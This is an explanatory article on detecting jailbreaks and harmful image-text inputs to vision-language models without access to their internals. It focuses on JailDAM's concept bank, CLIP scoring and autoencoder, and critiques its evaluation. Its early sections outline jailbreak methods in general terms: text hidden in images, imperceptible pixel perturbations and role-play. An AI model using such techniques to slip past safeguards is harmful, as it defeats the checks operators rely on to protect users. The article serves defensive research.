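# Black-box detection of harmful multimodal inputs to AI models

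## What counts as a harmful multimodal input, and what does black-box mean?

Black-box detection of harmful multimodal inputs uses a separate program to screen images and text before an AI model answers them. The program has no access to the model's inner workings. The models it protects are vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text together and answer in text. Examples include chat assistants that accept photographs and openly available models such as LLaVA. Developers train VLMs to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways around the training. A detector adds another check by scoring each input. The operator then blocks any input that scores above a chosen threshold, or passes it on with a warning.

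Many detectors read the numbers inside the model they protect (the protected model). A company that builds a product on someone else's proprietary model cannot do this, because it only sends inputs and receives answers. It can use a black-box detector, which does not need those numbers. Some black-box detectors also need no collection of harmful examples. For instance, *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares each input with a bank of short phrases that name harmful things.

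### How an image and a text reach a VLM

A VLM is a language model with an image encoder attached. The text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a list of numbers. The encoder turns the image into a series of such lists, and a small projection network converts these to the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes image and text through the same layers as one sequence. The intermediate numbers at each layer are the model's hidden states. The other internal quantity that detectors use is the gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if a given weight or part of the input changed slightly.

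### Kinds of harmful input

The simplest case is a plainly harmful request. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks how to hack into sensitive government databases. A VLM with ordinary safety training usually refuses. A jailbreak is an input built to make the model answer anyway, and it may contain the same question in an altered form. Liang and colleagues cite attacks that led VLMs to answer 96% of the unsafe questions in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

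An image can also be harmful in itself, even when the text sent with it is innocent. *ShieldVLM* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts an image as safe only if it is free of hate symbols, pornography and other harmful imagery. A sensitive topic alone does not make an image unsafe, though. *HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of image-text pairs, gives the example of a wheelchair symbol, which relates to disability but is harmless in itself.

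Some images and texts are harmful only in combination. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) describe a photograph of a rooftop paired with the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Neither is alarming alone, but together they suggest that someone is thinking of suicide. Cui and colleagues distinguish five ways this can happen. The image can change the meaning of a word, or it can supply a setting that makes ordinary behaviour offensive, such as telling jokes at a funeral. A visual symbol can work as a metaphor, or the pair can imply a threat that neither part states. The harm can also depend on cultural knowledge. For example, chrysanthemums at a wedding are an insult where people associate them with mourning.

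Lee and colleagues sort image-text pairs into five combinations: both parts are unsafe, only the image is unsafe, only the text is unsafe, both are safe but harmful together, or both are safe and harmless together. Palaskar and colleagues use a finer scheme, in which annotators rate the image, the text and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content touches a harmful subject without harmful intent, as when a student shows a page from a chemistry textbook and asks what one could make with the mixtures. About four in ten of their 8,187 pairs are borderline, and a model should answer these helpfully. Most detectors give only two labels, so whoever tests them has to count borderline cases as either safe or unsafe.

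In practice, a written policy defines what counts as "harmful", so a detection score measures agreement with that particular policy. The thirteen categories in Nian and colleagues' experiments include malware and hate speech, but also legal opinions, financial advice and health consultation, so a question about managing an illness can count as a harmful input. Lee and colleagues also have a category for specialised advice.

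### Structure-based and perturbation-based attacks

A structure-based attack puts the harmful request in the visible content of an image, for instance as written words, and pairs it with bland text, such as an instruction to follow what the picture shows. Anyone who looked at the image would notice the request, but a filter that reads only the user's typed text would miss it. Such an input is a jailbreak and, in Lee and colleagues' scheme, also an unsafe image with a safe text, so the kinds of harm overlap.

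A perturbation-based attack makes small computed changes to an image's pixels, which a person may not notice. Pixel values, unlike words, can vary by tiny amounts, so an attacker has many possible changes to choose from. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, another version of the same work, that attackers compute these changes from gradients, whereas attacks that manipulate the visible or written prompt usually don't need gradients. They also cite an attack in which one altered image gets a model to comply with many different harmful requests. Purely textual jailbreaks such as role-play also work on VLMs.

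JailDAM targets structure-based attacks. According to the paper, adversarial training, which means training the protected model on perturbed images, already works well against pixel changes. But an operator who does not own the model and cannot retrain it can't use this defense.

### What black-box rules out

A black-box detector does not need the weights, hidden states or gradients of the model it protects. The term "black-box" applies only to the protected model, so the detector may still run any open model on its operator's own computers and read all of that model's internal values. A white-box detector reads the protected model's hidden states or gradients.

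Black-box detectors also differ in how much they interact with the protected model. JailDAM scores an input before the model receives it and needs no response from the model. JailGuard, an older method, sends altered copies of the input to the model and compares its responses, so it needs to query the model repeatedly.

Researchers disagree about which methods count as black-box. Nian and colleagues mark JailGuard as incompatible with black-box use, along with LlavaGuard, a VLM fine-tuned to rate images for safety. Liang and colleagues list JailGuard among the methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. If black-box means needing no access to the protected model's internals, Liang and colleagues are right about JailGuard, and LlavaGuard also qualifies because it is a separate model with its own weights. By that definition, JailDAM has more black-box competitors than its comparison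 table suggests.

### Access and training data are separate questions

Needing access to the protected model and needing harmful data are independent requirements, and there are methods for every combination. That same table makes them look like one requirement because it lists all six rival detectors as needing both.

| | No harmful examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| **No access to internals** | JailDAM | Guard models, such as ShieldVLM |
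| **Access to internals** | LoD (no attack examples, but some plainly harmful requests) | RCS |

Guard models are separate models that developers train or instruct to classify content as safe or unsafe. Liang and colleagues introduced LoD ("Learning to Detect"), and Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced RCS (Representational Contrastive Scoring) in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*. Both methods use the protected model's hidden states, and RCS learns from both harmless and malicious inputs.

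LoD fits its cell only with the qualification in brackets. Its final stage trains only on safe inputs, but an earlier stage trains small classifiers on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs, with the unsafe ones taken from AdvBench. Liang and colleagues did not apply any jailbreak technique to those requests, so LoD trains on harmful examples but not on attacks. Hua and colleagues built a simpler detector for comparison, which fits the cell without qualification. It trains only on harmless inputs and measures how far a new input's hidden states lie from theirs.

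A smaller qualification applies to JailDAM. It trains on no harmful images or requests, but its bank is a list of phrases describing harmful concepts, which a language model wrote from a policy.

### Embeddings, CLIP and cosine similarity

To compare an image with a phrase, a program has to turn both into numbers of the same kind. JailDAM does this with CLIP, an openly available pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the input. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on images and their captions, so that an image and a fitting caption receive similar embeddings.

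The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

that is, the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they stand at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose embeddings had only three entries, and a photograph of banknotes had the embedding (2, 1, 2), the phrase "counterfeit currency" had (1, 2, 2), and the phrase "racial slurs" had (2, −2, −1). Each embedding has length 3, so the similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by 3 × 3 = 9. For the photograph and "counterfeit currency", the similarity is (2 + 2 + 4)/9 = 8/9, or about 0.89. For the photograph and "racial slurs", it is (4 − 2 − 2)/9 = 0. Both phrases are among JailDAM's sample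 concepts, but the numbers are invented, and real CLIP similarities between images and texts fall in a much narrower range.

CLIP's embedding of a photograph of counterfeit currency lies close to its embedding of the phrase "counterfeit currency", whether a forger or a bank clerk took the picture. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with descriptions, so this closeness reflects the picture's topic, and a detector needs a further step to judge harm.

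### The four test sets

Nian and colleagues tested JailDAM on three collections of jailbreaks and one of harmless questions. Hua and colleagues later used the same setup with a newer version of the harmless set.

- MM-SafetyBench contains 5,040 image-text pairs in 13 scenarios, with images that relate to a harmful query.
- FigStep puts harmful instructions into images and pairs them with harmless-looking text. Its question set has 500 questions on 10 topics that the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta restrict.
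- JailBreakV-28K starts from 2,000 malicious queries. It has 20,000 text jailbreaks, made with techniques first developed against text-only models, and 8,000 image-based ones.
- MM-Vet is an ordinary ability test with 218 samples, which exercise six vision-language skills in various combinations. It supplies the harmless inputs.

Lee and colleagues classify both MM-SafetyBench and FigStep as pairing an unsafe image with safe text. Good results on these benchmarks therefore don't show whether a detector can catch image-text pairs that are harmful only together. There are also only 218 harmless samples, so each false alarm raises the false positive rate by almost half a percentage point.

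### How to read the scores

Once a detector has a threshold, it either flags a harmful input or misses it, and either flags a harmless input or lets it pass. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags.

Precision and recall can differ sharply. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) reports that OpenAI's moderation service had 82% precision but 16% recall on images that are harmless individually and harmful in combination. Its false positive rate was 3.5%. Precision also depends on how common harm is. The test had about as many harmful cases as harmless ones. If one input in a hundred were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 5%.

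AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful input scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score harmless inputs higher than harmful ones.

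AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) summarises precision over all levels of recall. Its chance level equals the share of harmful inputs in the test, rather than a fixed 0.5. Nian and colleagues used 528 jailbreaks and 218 harmless samples, so a detector that guessed at random would score about 0.71 overall. This dependence can make AUPRC misleading. In their tests, the larger version of VLGuard, a LLaVA model with extra safety training, has an AUROC of 0.50 on each of the three jailbreak sets, no better than chance. Its AUPRC ranges from 0.33 on FigStep to 0.76 on MM-SafetyBench, probably because the sets contain different numbers of jailbreaks.

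AUROC is safer to compare across tests, but problems with the labels still affect it. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examined 1,400 HoliSafe cases in which the image and text are each safe and only some of the pairs are harmful. In principle, telling the harmful pairs from the safe ones should require both parts. But Molmo2-O-7B reached an AUROC of 0.914 from the text of the request alone, and seven of the fourteen models ranked the cases better without the image than with it. A detector could therefore do well on this part of HoliSafe while hardly using the images.

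## How does a stored bank of harmful concepts detect harm without harmful examples?

JailDAM stores a bank of phrases describing harmful concepts and trains only on harmless examples. It uses CLIP to measure how close each input is to every phrase in the bank. It then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, on the measurements from harmless inputs. If the autoencoder rebuilds a new input's measurements poorly, JailDAM flags that input.

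### Writing the phrases

Nian and colleagues start from a policy's list of forbidden categories, such as illegal activity and hate speech. For each category, they prompt GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for 40 to 50 concepts of one to four words. The concepts should cover the features that help someone recognise the problem, the broader classes it belongs to, and the settings where it commonly appears. The prompt also includes eight sample phrases for privacy, such as "tracking pixels" and "biometric leaks". The same eight phrases appear in the paper's main text as GPT-4o's output for that category, so they are poor evidence of what the model produces on its own.

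The paper prints two lists in full, with 42 phrases for illegal activity and 41 for hate speech. The experiments use 40 per category, or 520 phrases if the bank covers the thirteen categories named in the paper's prompts for rival detectors. Most of the printed phrases are plainly about harm, such as "human trafficking" and "neo-Nazi symbols", but others name ordinary things associated with it, such as "social media posts", "online forums" and "hate crime legislation". A simple rule that flagged anything close to a phrase in the bank would therefore flag a lot of innocent material.

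The three-part prompt follows *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that scores an image on a set of readable concepts, then chooses a class from those scores alone. Earlier versions needed people to label the concepts in the training images. Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 write the concepts and used CLIP to score the images on them. On ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, their classifier reached 72.0% accuracy with 4,505 concepts, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network it was built from. Concept scores can thus keep most of the information needed to classify an image. But their classifier still learned from labelled images of every class, and JailDAM has no labelled images of harm.

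Oikarinen and colleagues also filtered their lists, deleting concepts longer than 30 characters, concepts whose similarity to another was above 0.9, and concepts that CLIP hardly found in the training images. Nian and colleagues report no such filters, and their list for illegal activity contains both "fake documentation" and "document forgery", as well as counterfeit goods, counterfeit electronics and counterfeit currency. Near-duplicates add little information. It's also unclear what an image of "insider trading" would look like, so the similarity between that phrase and a photograph may mean very little. JailDAM could not use the training-image filter unchanged, though, because its training images are harmless and the filter would tend to remove the phrases that name the worst things.

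### Comparing an input with the bank

CLIP's text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding, and these embeddings form the bank. When an input arrives, CLIP encodes its text and its image separately, and JailDAM compares each of the two embeddings with the whole bank. For an embedding e and the phrases p₁, p₂ and so on, the weight of phrase i is

zᵢ = exp(e · pᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(e · pⱼ / √d),

where d is the number of entries in an embedding. This function is a softmax. It turns any list of similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, with larger weights for closer phrases. JailDAM then joins the weights for the text and the weights for the image into one list, Z. With 520 phrases, Z would hold 1,040 numbers.

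It makes sense to handle text and images separately because CLIP places them in different regions of its shared space, so two texts are usually much closer to each other than a text is to an image. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) reports similarities of 0.70 to 0.90 between text prompts, and far lower ones between prompts and images. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports average similarities of about 0.3 within each type and close to zero between the two, using photographs and captions from MS-COCO, a common test collection. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) could distinguish every image embedding in MS-COCO from every caption embedding using just two of the 512 entries. The text of a request therefore tends to lie closer to the phrases in the bank than any image does, whatever the image shows.

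A separate softmax for each half removes this difference, because adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the weights unchanged. It also removes useful information about how close an input is to the bank as a whole. Suppose one image has similarities of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.18 to three harmful phrases, and another has 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08. The first image is closer to all three phrases, yet both images get the same weights. So Z records how close an input is to each harmful phrase only relative to the others.

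Not all of the earlier methods that JailDAM builds on have this gap. These methods come from out-of-distribution detection, which identifies inputs outside the classes a system knows. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) introduced Maximum Concept Matching, which compares an image with textual concepts in a shared embedding space and needs no task-specific training. On a hard test with similar-looking classes, it improved AUROC by 13.1% over a common method that used only images.

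In *COOD*, Liu, Nian and colleagues (2024), three of whom later worked on JailDAM, extended the idea to images with several labels. They asked GPT-4 for features, broader classes and commonly associated items for each known class, nearly the same three requests as in JailDAM's prompt. They then added negative concepts, dictionary words chosen for being far from the known classes. For each set of concepts, COOD averages the image's similarity to the few closest members. An image scores as more familiar the closer it is to the class names and the farther it is from the negative words. The method reached an average AUROC of about 0.95 on two collections of photographs.

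COOD has words for both sides of the distinction, so it can measure which side an image is closer to. JailDAM has words only for the harmful side and uses examples of harmless inputs instead of a list of every harmless topic users might raise, which would be very hard to write.

### What the autoencoder learns

The autoencoder D receives the list Z for a harmless input and tries to give the same list back. Training adjusts D to minimise

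E[MSE(D(Z), Z)],

where MSE (mean squared error) is the average squared difference between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones, and E is the average over harmless training inputs. The network has to squeeze the list through a compressed form, so it can't just copy the numbers. It does well only if lists from harmless inputs have regularities that it can exploit.

Harmless inputs may have regular patterns of similarity to harmful concepts even when the two are unrelated. CLIP assigns a similarity to every pair, including a photograph of a dog and "money laundering", and some phrases lie fairly close to almost everything. Levi and Gilboa found that CLIP places common concepts nearer the average embedding, and that an embedding near the average has a higher mean similarity to all the others. "Social media posts" is probably nearer the average than "cultural artifact looting". If so, pictures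 of a dog, a bridge and a receipt will all tend to be closer to the first phrase than to the second. An input close to "tax evasion" will also usually be close to "money laundering", so the autoencoder can store one number for a group of related phrases. Nian and colleagues do not examine these patterns directly, so this account of why the method works is plausible but untested.

This invented example uses only the image half of Z and a bank of three phrases: "social media posts", "counterfeit currency" and "racial slurs". Suppose harmless images typically get weights near (0.40, 0.32, 0.28), and the autoencoder has learned to return those numbers. A new holiday photograph gets (0.41, 0.31, 0.28), so its error is (0.01² + 0.01² + 0²)/3, or about 0.00007. A photograph of banknotes on a printing press gets (0.30, 0.48, 0.22), so its error is about 0.013, nearly 200 times as large. With a threshold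 anywhere between those two errors, JailDAM would flag only the banknotes.

The error measures how unusual the pattern is, so the result depends heavily on the training examples. If few harmless training images showed money, a bank clerk's photograph of the same notes would also get a high error. If many did, the autoencoder would learn to rebuild this pattern, and the forger's image would pass too unless his text raised the error. Hua and colleagues later found that JailDAM's precision falls sharply when the harmless inputs are of an unfamiliar kind.

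Training on harmless inputs also lets an operator set the threshold without attack data. For example, the operator could compute the errors of harmless inputs kept out of training and choose the value that 95% of them stay below. The detector would then flag about 5% of similar harmless traffic. But this procedure doesn't measure how many attacks the detector would catch.

Like JailDAM, the white-box method LoD (Liang et al., *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks*, 2025) ends by training an autoencoder on safe inputs and treating a high reconstruction error as a sign of attack. But LoD's autoencoder reconstructs the outputs of small classifiers that LoD trains on hidden states, while JailDAM's reconstructs similarities to phrases, so JailDAM needs neither hidden states nor harmful requests.

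### How much information survives the softmax?

JailDAM's softmax divides by √d, a step that comes from the attention mechanism in language models and suits long vectors. A random vector whose d entries each vary by about 1 has a length of about √d, and the dot product of two such vectors is typically about √d in size, so the division brings it back to about 1. But programs usually normalise CLIP embeddings to length 1. The dot product of two normalised embeddings is their cosine similarity, which can't exceed 1, so dividing it by √d makes it tiny.

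Suppose an image has cosines of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.18 to three phrases, and the embeddings have 768 entries, as in one of the larger versions of CLIP. The square root of 768 is about 27.7, so the inputs to the softmax are 0.0108, 0.0079 and 0.0065. The resulting weights are 0.3341, 0.3332 and 0.3327, which are nearly equal even though the differences between the cosines are substantial for CLIP. Even a phrase with the highest possible cosine, 1, would get a weight only 7.5% larger than a phrase with the lowest possible cosine, −1. CLIP's own training instead divides cosines by a small number, which enlarges the differences. Dividing by 0.01 would give the closest of the three phrases a weight of 0.9997.

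The information isn't lost, however. For weights this flat, a good approximation with M phrases is

zᵢ ≈ (1/M) × (1 + (cᵢ − c̄)/√d),

where cᵢ is the cosine to phrase i and c̄ is the average cosine over the bank. Each weight is thus a constant plus a heavily shrunken copy of the cosine's distance from the average. In a bank of 520 phrases, the constant is about 0.0019, and a phrase whose cosine is 0.10 above average gets a weight less than 0.4% higher. Ordinary computer arithmetic can still represent such differences.

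The harder problem is that the autoencoder may learn almost nothing from the harmless training examples. It could reach a very small error by ignoring its input and returning 1/520 for every phrase, which would leave training little to improve. The error for a new input would then be proportional to the variance of its cosines across the bank, summed over text and image. An input much closer to a few harmful phrases than to the rest would score high, and one about equally close to all of them would score low. That might still be a good detector, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and not on their size.

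All this assumes that the embeddings have length 1, but Nian and colleagues do not say whether they normalise them. Without normalisation, the weights are much less even. Levi and Gilboa studied unnormalised embeddings from the version of CLIP that produces 512 entries. After they subtracted the average image embedding, the vectors were about 7.6 long, and their figures imply a length of about 10 with the average included. If the phrases' embeddings were also about 10 long, the same three cosines would give weights of roughly 0.44, 0.31 and 0.26. The autoencoder would then have clear patterns to learn, much like those in the invented example. JailDAM's rule of updating its bank when the largest weight passes a threshold also makes more sense if the weights differ noticeably. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose whether to normalise, because that choice determines what the autoencoder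 does.

### The authors' own test

JailDAM's overall AUROC was 0.955 on Nian and colleagues' 528 jailbreaks and 218 harmless inputs. The best competitors, GradSafe-7B (0.851) and HiddenDetect-13B (0.843), both use the protected model's internals. JailDAM's AUROC was similar across the separate attack sets: 0.947 on MM-SafetyBench, 0.961 on FigStep and 0.947 on JailBreakV-28K. However, the smaller version of HiddenDetect had a slightly higher AUPRC than JailDAM on MM-SafetyBench (0.935 against 0.916).

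The lead over the other methods is large, but some of them may not have worked as intended. LlavaGuard's smaller version had an AUROC of 0.755, but its larger version had only 0.380, well below chance. Nian and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the underlying language models. JailGuard also scored below chance overall, at 0.477, although it reached 0.803 on JailBreakV-28K. GradSafe was designed for text-only models, so Nian and colleagues had to adapt it to images.

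JailDAM's figures also vary within the paper. In a separate test of the bank updates, the full method has an AUROC of 0.945 on FigStep and 0.873 on JailBreakV-28K, both lower than in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why. The proportions in its results fit a split of 328 attacks from MM-SafetyBench, 150 from JailBreakV-28K and 50 from FigStep. With that split, the lower figures would reduce the overall AUROC to about 0.93, and switching off the updates would reduce it further to about 0.88. A fixed bank would still score slightly higher than GradSafe-7B, but a different choice of test inputs could easily change that margin.

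More seriously, Nian and colleagues do not clearly state which harmless inputs they used to train the autoencoder. The only harmless collection they name is MM-Vet, and the test seems to use all 218 of its samples. If the training inputs also came from MM-Vet, some or all of the harmless test inputs were also used in training. The autoencoder would rebuild those unusually well, and the AUROC would be too high. If the training inputs came from somewhere else, this problem does not arise, and the result is more impressive.

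The harmless inputs also look very different from the attacks. Each image in *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) shows a key phrase from a harmful question, either as black letters on a white background, as a generated picture of the thing it names, or as both, one above the other. The accompanying text follows a fixed form. It says that the image shows a phrase, then asks for, say, the steps to make "this product". MM-Vet consists of ordinary questions about ordinary images. An autoencoder trained on ordinary questions could give a high error to the fixed wording or the printed letters, whatever the phrase. Ruling this out would require harmless inputs in the same format, such as an image of the word "birdhouse" with the same request for instructions, but the test included none.

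### The size of the bank

Nian and colleagues also tested eight sizes, from 5 to 100 phrases per category. AUROC rose steeply between 5 and 15, stayed about level up to 40, and fell slightly between 40 and 100. They conclude that 20 to 40 phrases give the best balance and used 40 in their other experiments.

The steep rise at the start shows that the detector uses the bank, since five phrases are too few to cover a category like illegal activity. The later decline is harder to explain. GPT-4o may run out of distinct phrases and add near-duplicates or vague ones. A larger bank also spreads the softmax over more phrases, so each weight becomes smaller.

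This test doesn't show that the phrases have to be about harm. Each phrase gives the autoencoder one more measurement of the input, and a few hundred unrelated phrases about food, weather and furniture would also describe an input in some detail. If an autoencoder with those phrases did nearly as well, the harmful concepts would matter much less than the method's name suggests. The paper reports no comparison with such an autoencoder, or with one that rebuilds the CLIP embeddings directly. Phrases may not be essential on these benchmarks, since Hua and colleagues' simple detector, trained only on harmless inputs, got nearly perfect results without them. But that detector reads the protected model's hidden states, so its results don't show how well CLIP would do without a bank.

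### What "no harmful data" means

JailDAM trains on no harmful images or requests. Most of its knowledge of harm comes from GPT-4o, which can list concepts such as "dog whistles" and "wildlife smuggling" only because it has learned from text about them. CLIP must also have been trained on something similar to match a picture with such a phrase. Other companies collected and processed that material, so the operator of JailDAM doesn't have to. Oikarinen and colleagues call their models label-free in a similar sense, because they avoided labelling concepts by relying on models that had already learned them.

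If a policy adds a new category, GPT-4o can write phrases for it in one step. The operator must then retrain the autoencoder, because the list it rebuilds is now longer, but retraining again requires only harmless inputs.

The evidence that JailDAM can catch kinds of harm nobody prepared it for is weaker, because its bank and the main benchmark seem to share their categories. The thirteen categories in Nian and colleagues' paper match MM-SafetyBench's scenarios one by one and in the same order, with a few new names. For example, "pornography" becomes "sex" and "political lobbying" becomes "political sensitivity". Nian and colleagues give this list in the prompts for the rival detectors and do not explicitly say that they also used it to build the bank. But they call one of the bank's categories "Privacy Violence", which is MM-SafetyBench's own unusual label for violations of privacy, so the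 bank's categories probably came from the benchmark.

The overlap may go further than the categories. GPT-4 wrote the questions in MM-SafetyBench and picked out the key phrases that the images show. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, wrote the phrases in the bank. So the test partly compares GPT-4's short phrases for illegal activity with GPT-4o's, and about 62% of the attacks appear to come from MM-SafetyBench. JailDAM's AUROC was slightly higher on FigStep than on MM-SafetyBench, so the overlap can't fully explain the results. But FigStep's topics come from company usage policies too, and it supplied only about 50 of the attacks in the test. A better check would be to leave a category such as fraud out of the bank and see whether JailDAM still catches attacks about fraud, but Nian and colleagues do not report such a check.

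A bank that shares the benchmark's categories also adopts its definition of harm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues note that the key phrases in their legal, financial and health scenarios are typically not harmful. They include these scenarios because a model may give unsafe advice outside its expertise. The three scenarios make up 24% of the questions. Another 18% concern political lobbying and government decisions, where the benchmark requires a model to withhold its opinions. A bank that covers these subjects will contain many everyday phrases about medicine, money and politics. Such phrases would describe normal use of a company's health assistant, so the company would have to drop those categories or train the autoencoder on many medical questions.

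Attack examples may also have influenced the size of the bank. The paper compares bank sizes on the detection task, which requires labelled jailbreaks, and then settles on 40 phrases per category. An operator without attack examples could not repeat that comparison. The effect is probably small, because every size between 15 and 40 gave about the same AUROC.

Some recent defences for text-only language models store actual attacks. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) keeps a database of known attacks and retrieves from it to infer the intent behind a new request. *SafetyMem* (Wang, Ni and colleagues) condenses past jailbreak attempts into attack patterns and adds rules that it refines after each missed attack. Such a database can record how an attack works, such as by wrapping the request in a role-play. JailDAM's phrases name only subjects, so JailDAM can notice an unfamiliar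 trick only if the trick changes the pattern of similarities. But a database of attacks is empty until someone has collected them, whereas the operator of a new service can have JailDAM's bank on the first day.

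## How can a detector adapt to new inputs while it is running?

GPT-4o writes JailDAM's bank of phrases before the detector receives any traffic, so the bank initially covers only the kinds of harm that the policy lists. Attackers then change their topics and formats, and ordinary users also bring new material. Such a difference between the training inputs and the inputs in use is called a distribution shift. Test-time adaptation changes a system during use to follow these shifts. It relies on the inputs that the system receives, which are not labelled as harmful or harmless.

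### Parameters, prompts and caches

Most work on test-time adaptation concerns classifiers that sort photographs into named classes. Some methods update the classifier's own parameters. A well-known one, TENT, lowers the entropy of the classifier's predictions for new images, which makes them more confident by concentrating probability on fewer classes. This needs no labels, but a confident prediction can still be wrong, and training on wrong predictions strengthens them. In experiments reported in *CLIPTTA* (2025), TENT's accuracy collapsed as it worked through the batches of test images.

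CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class. Prompt tuning adjusts the numbers that represent this text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For example, Test-Time Prompt Tuning (TPT) makes several altered views of each test image and tunes the prompt until the predictions for those views agree. This is slow because it requires computing gradients for every test image.

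Cache methods store examples instead and need no gradients. The Training-free Dynamic Adapter (TDA) keeps two caches. The positive cache holds embeddings of images that CLIP classified confidently, along with the predicted classes. The negative cache holds embeddings of uncertain images, along with classes they probably don't belong to. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the class scores for a new image x as

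scores(x) = f(x)·W + A(f(x)·Q₊)·L₊ − A(f(x)·Q₋)·L₋.

Here f(x) is the image's embedding and W contains the embeddings of the class names. Q₊ and Q₋ are the stored embeddings in the two caches, and L₊ and L₋ are their labels. The function A gives more weight to stored images that are closer to x. If x resembles images that CLIP confidently labelled "dog", x's score for "dog" goes up.

According to *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025), caches generally adapt better than tuned prompts and remain efficient. But the stored labels are the model's own guesses, and *Mitigating Cache Noise in Test-Time Adaptation for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) identifies wrong guesses as a key reason these caches do worse than caches filled with a few correctly labelled images.

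How much the cache helps also depends on the encoder used to search it. *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based Clip Adaptation* (2026) kept the stored images fixed and changed only this encoder. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the cache improved accuracy by at most 0.44 points with CLIP and by 19.7 points with DINOv2-L, an image-only encoder. DINOv2 couldn't replace CLIP in JailDAM, though, because it can't compare an image with a phrase.

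Nian and colleagues describe JailDAM's update as a training-free method like TDA. But JailDAM overwrites the phrases themselves, whereas TDA never changes W, so CLIP's original prediction always counts towards the score, however bad the cache becomes.

### When JailDAM updates its bank

JailDAM updates its bank when the largest softmax weight for an input's text or image crosses a threshold, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. According to the text and the update equation, JailDAM replaces a phrase when the largest weight is above the threshold. According to the caption of the overview figure, it does so when similarity to the bank is low. The released code should show which rule the experiments used.

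The high-similarity rule picks inputs that closely match a harmful phrase. Many of these may be attacks, but they involve subjects the bank already covers. The low-similarity rule picks inputs that match none of the phrases well, which could include a new kind of attack but would also include most ordinary requests. Neither rule can identify inputs that are both unfamiliar and harmful, which are the ones the bank needs.

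Neither rule uses the autoencoder's error, so JailDAM may update the bank after an input it passes as harmless and leave it unchanged after one it flags.

The threshold may also be hard to set. With 520 phrases and normalised embeddings of 768 entries, the largest weight always lies between about 0.00192 and 0.00207, so every input would pass a threshold of 0.001 and none would pass one of 0.01. The paper's description of the update doesn't include a threshold value.

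### Which phrase it replaces

JailDAM replaces the phrase in its bank with the lowest usage count, which Nian and colleagues define as how often JailDAM accessed the phrase for similarity computations during training. Taken literally, this definition would give every phrase the same count, because JailDAM compares each input with the whole bank. Nian and colleagues probably count how often a phrase was among the closest to an input.

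If so, JailDAM would tend to delete the phrases that name harm most specifically. All the training inputs are harmless, so the phrases with the lowest counts are those that harmless inputs rarely resemble. For example, "social media posts" would probably have a high count and be kept, while "neo-Nazi symbols" might have a low count and be deleted.

After the replacement, JailDAM resets the count for that position in the bank. If the count returns to zero and increases only during training, that position will also have the lowest count at the next update. Apart from ties, JailDAM would then keep overwriting the same entry. This would protect the other phrases, but the bank could hold only one new entry at a time. If the counts also increase during use, more of the bank can change. The paper doesn't make clear which of these happens.

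### What it stores instead

JailDAM does not store the new input itself. It finds the K phrases closest to the input's embedding S and subtracts their weighted average:

R = S − Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(sim(S, pᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(S, pⱼ)).

The remainder R, called the residual, should represent whatever the existing phrases do not explain.

Suppose embeddings have two entries, the input is (0.6, 0.8), and the two closest phrases are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The similarities are 0.6 and 0.8, so the weights are 0.450 and 0.550. The weighted average of the phrases is (0.450, 0.550), which leaves a residual of (0.150, 0.250).

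If the same input arrives again, its dot product with the new entry is 0.29, compared with 0.6 and 0.8 for the old phrases. The new entry points in almost the same direction as the input but is a much shorter vector. Rescaling it to length 1 would raise the dot product to 0.99, but the paper's equation does not include this step. A repeated attack may therefore match the entry it produced less well than it matches the original phrases.

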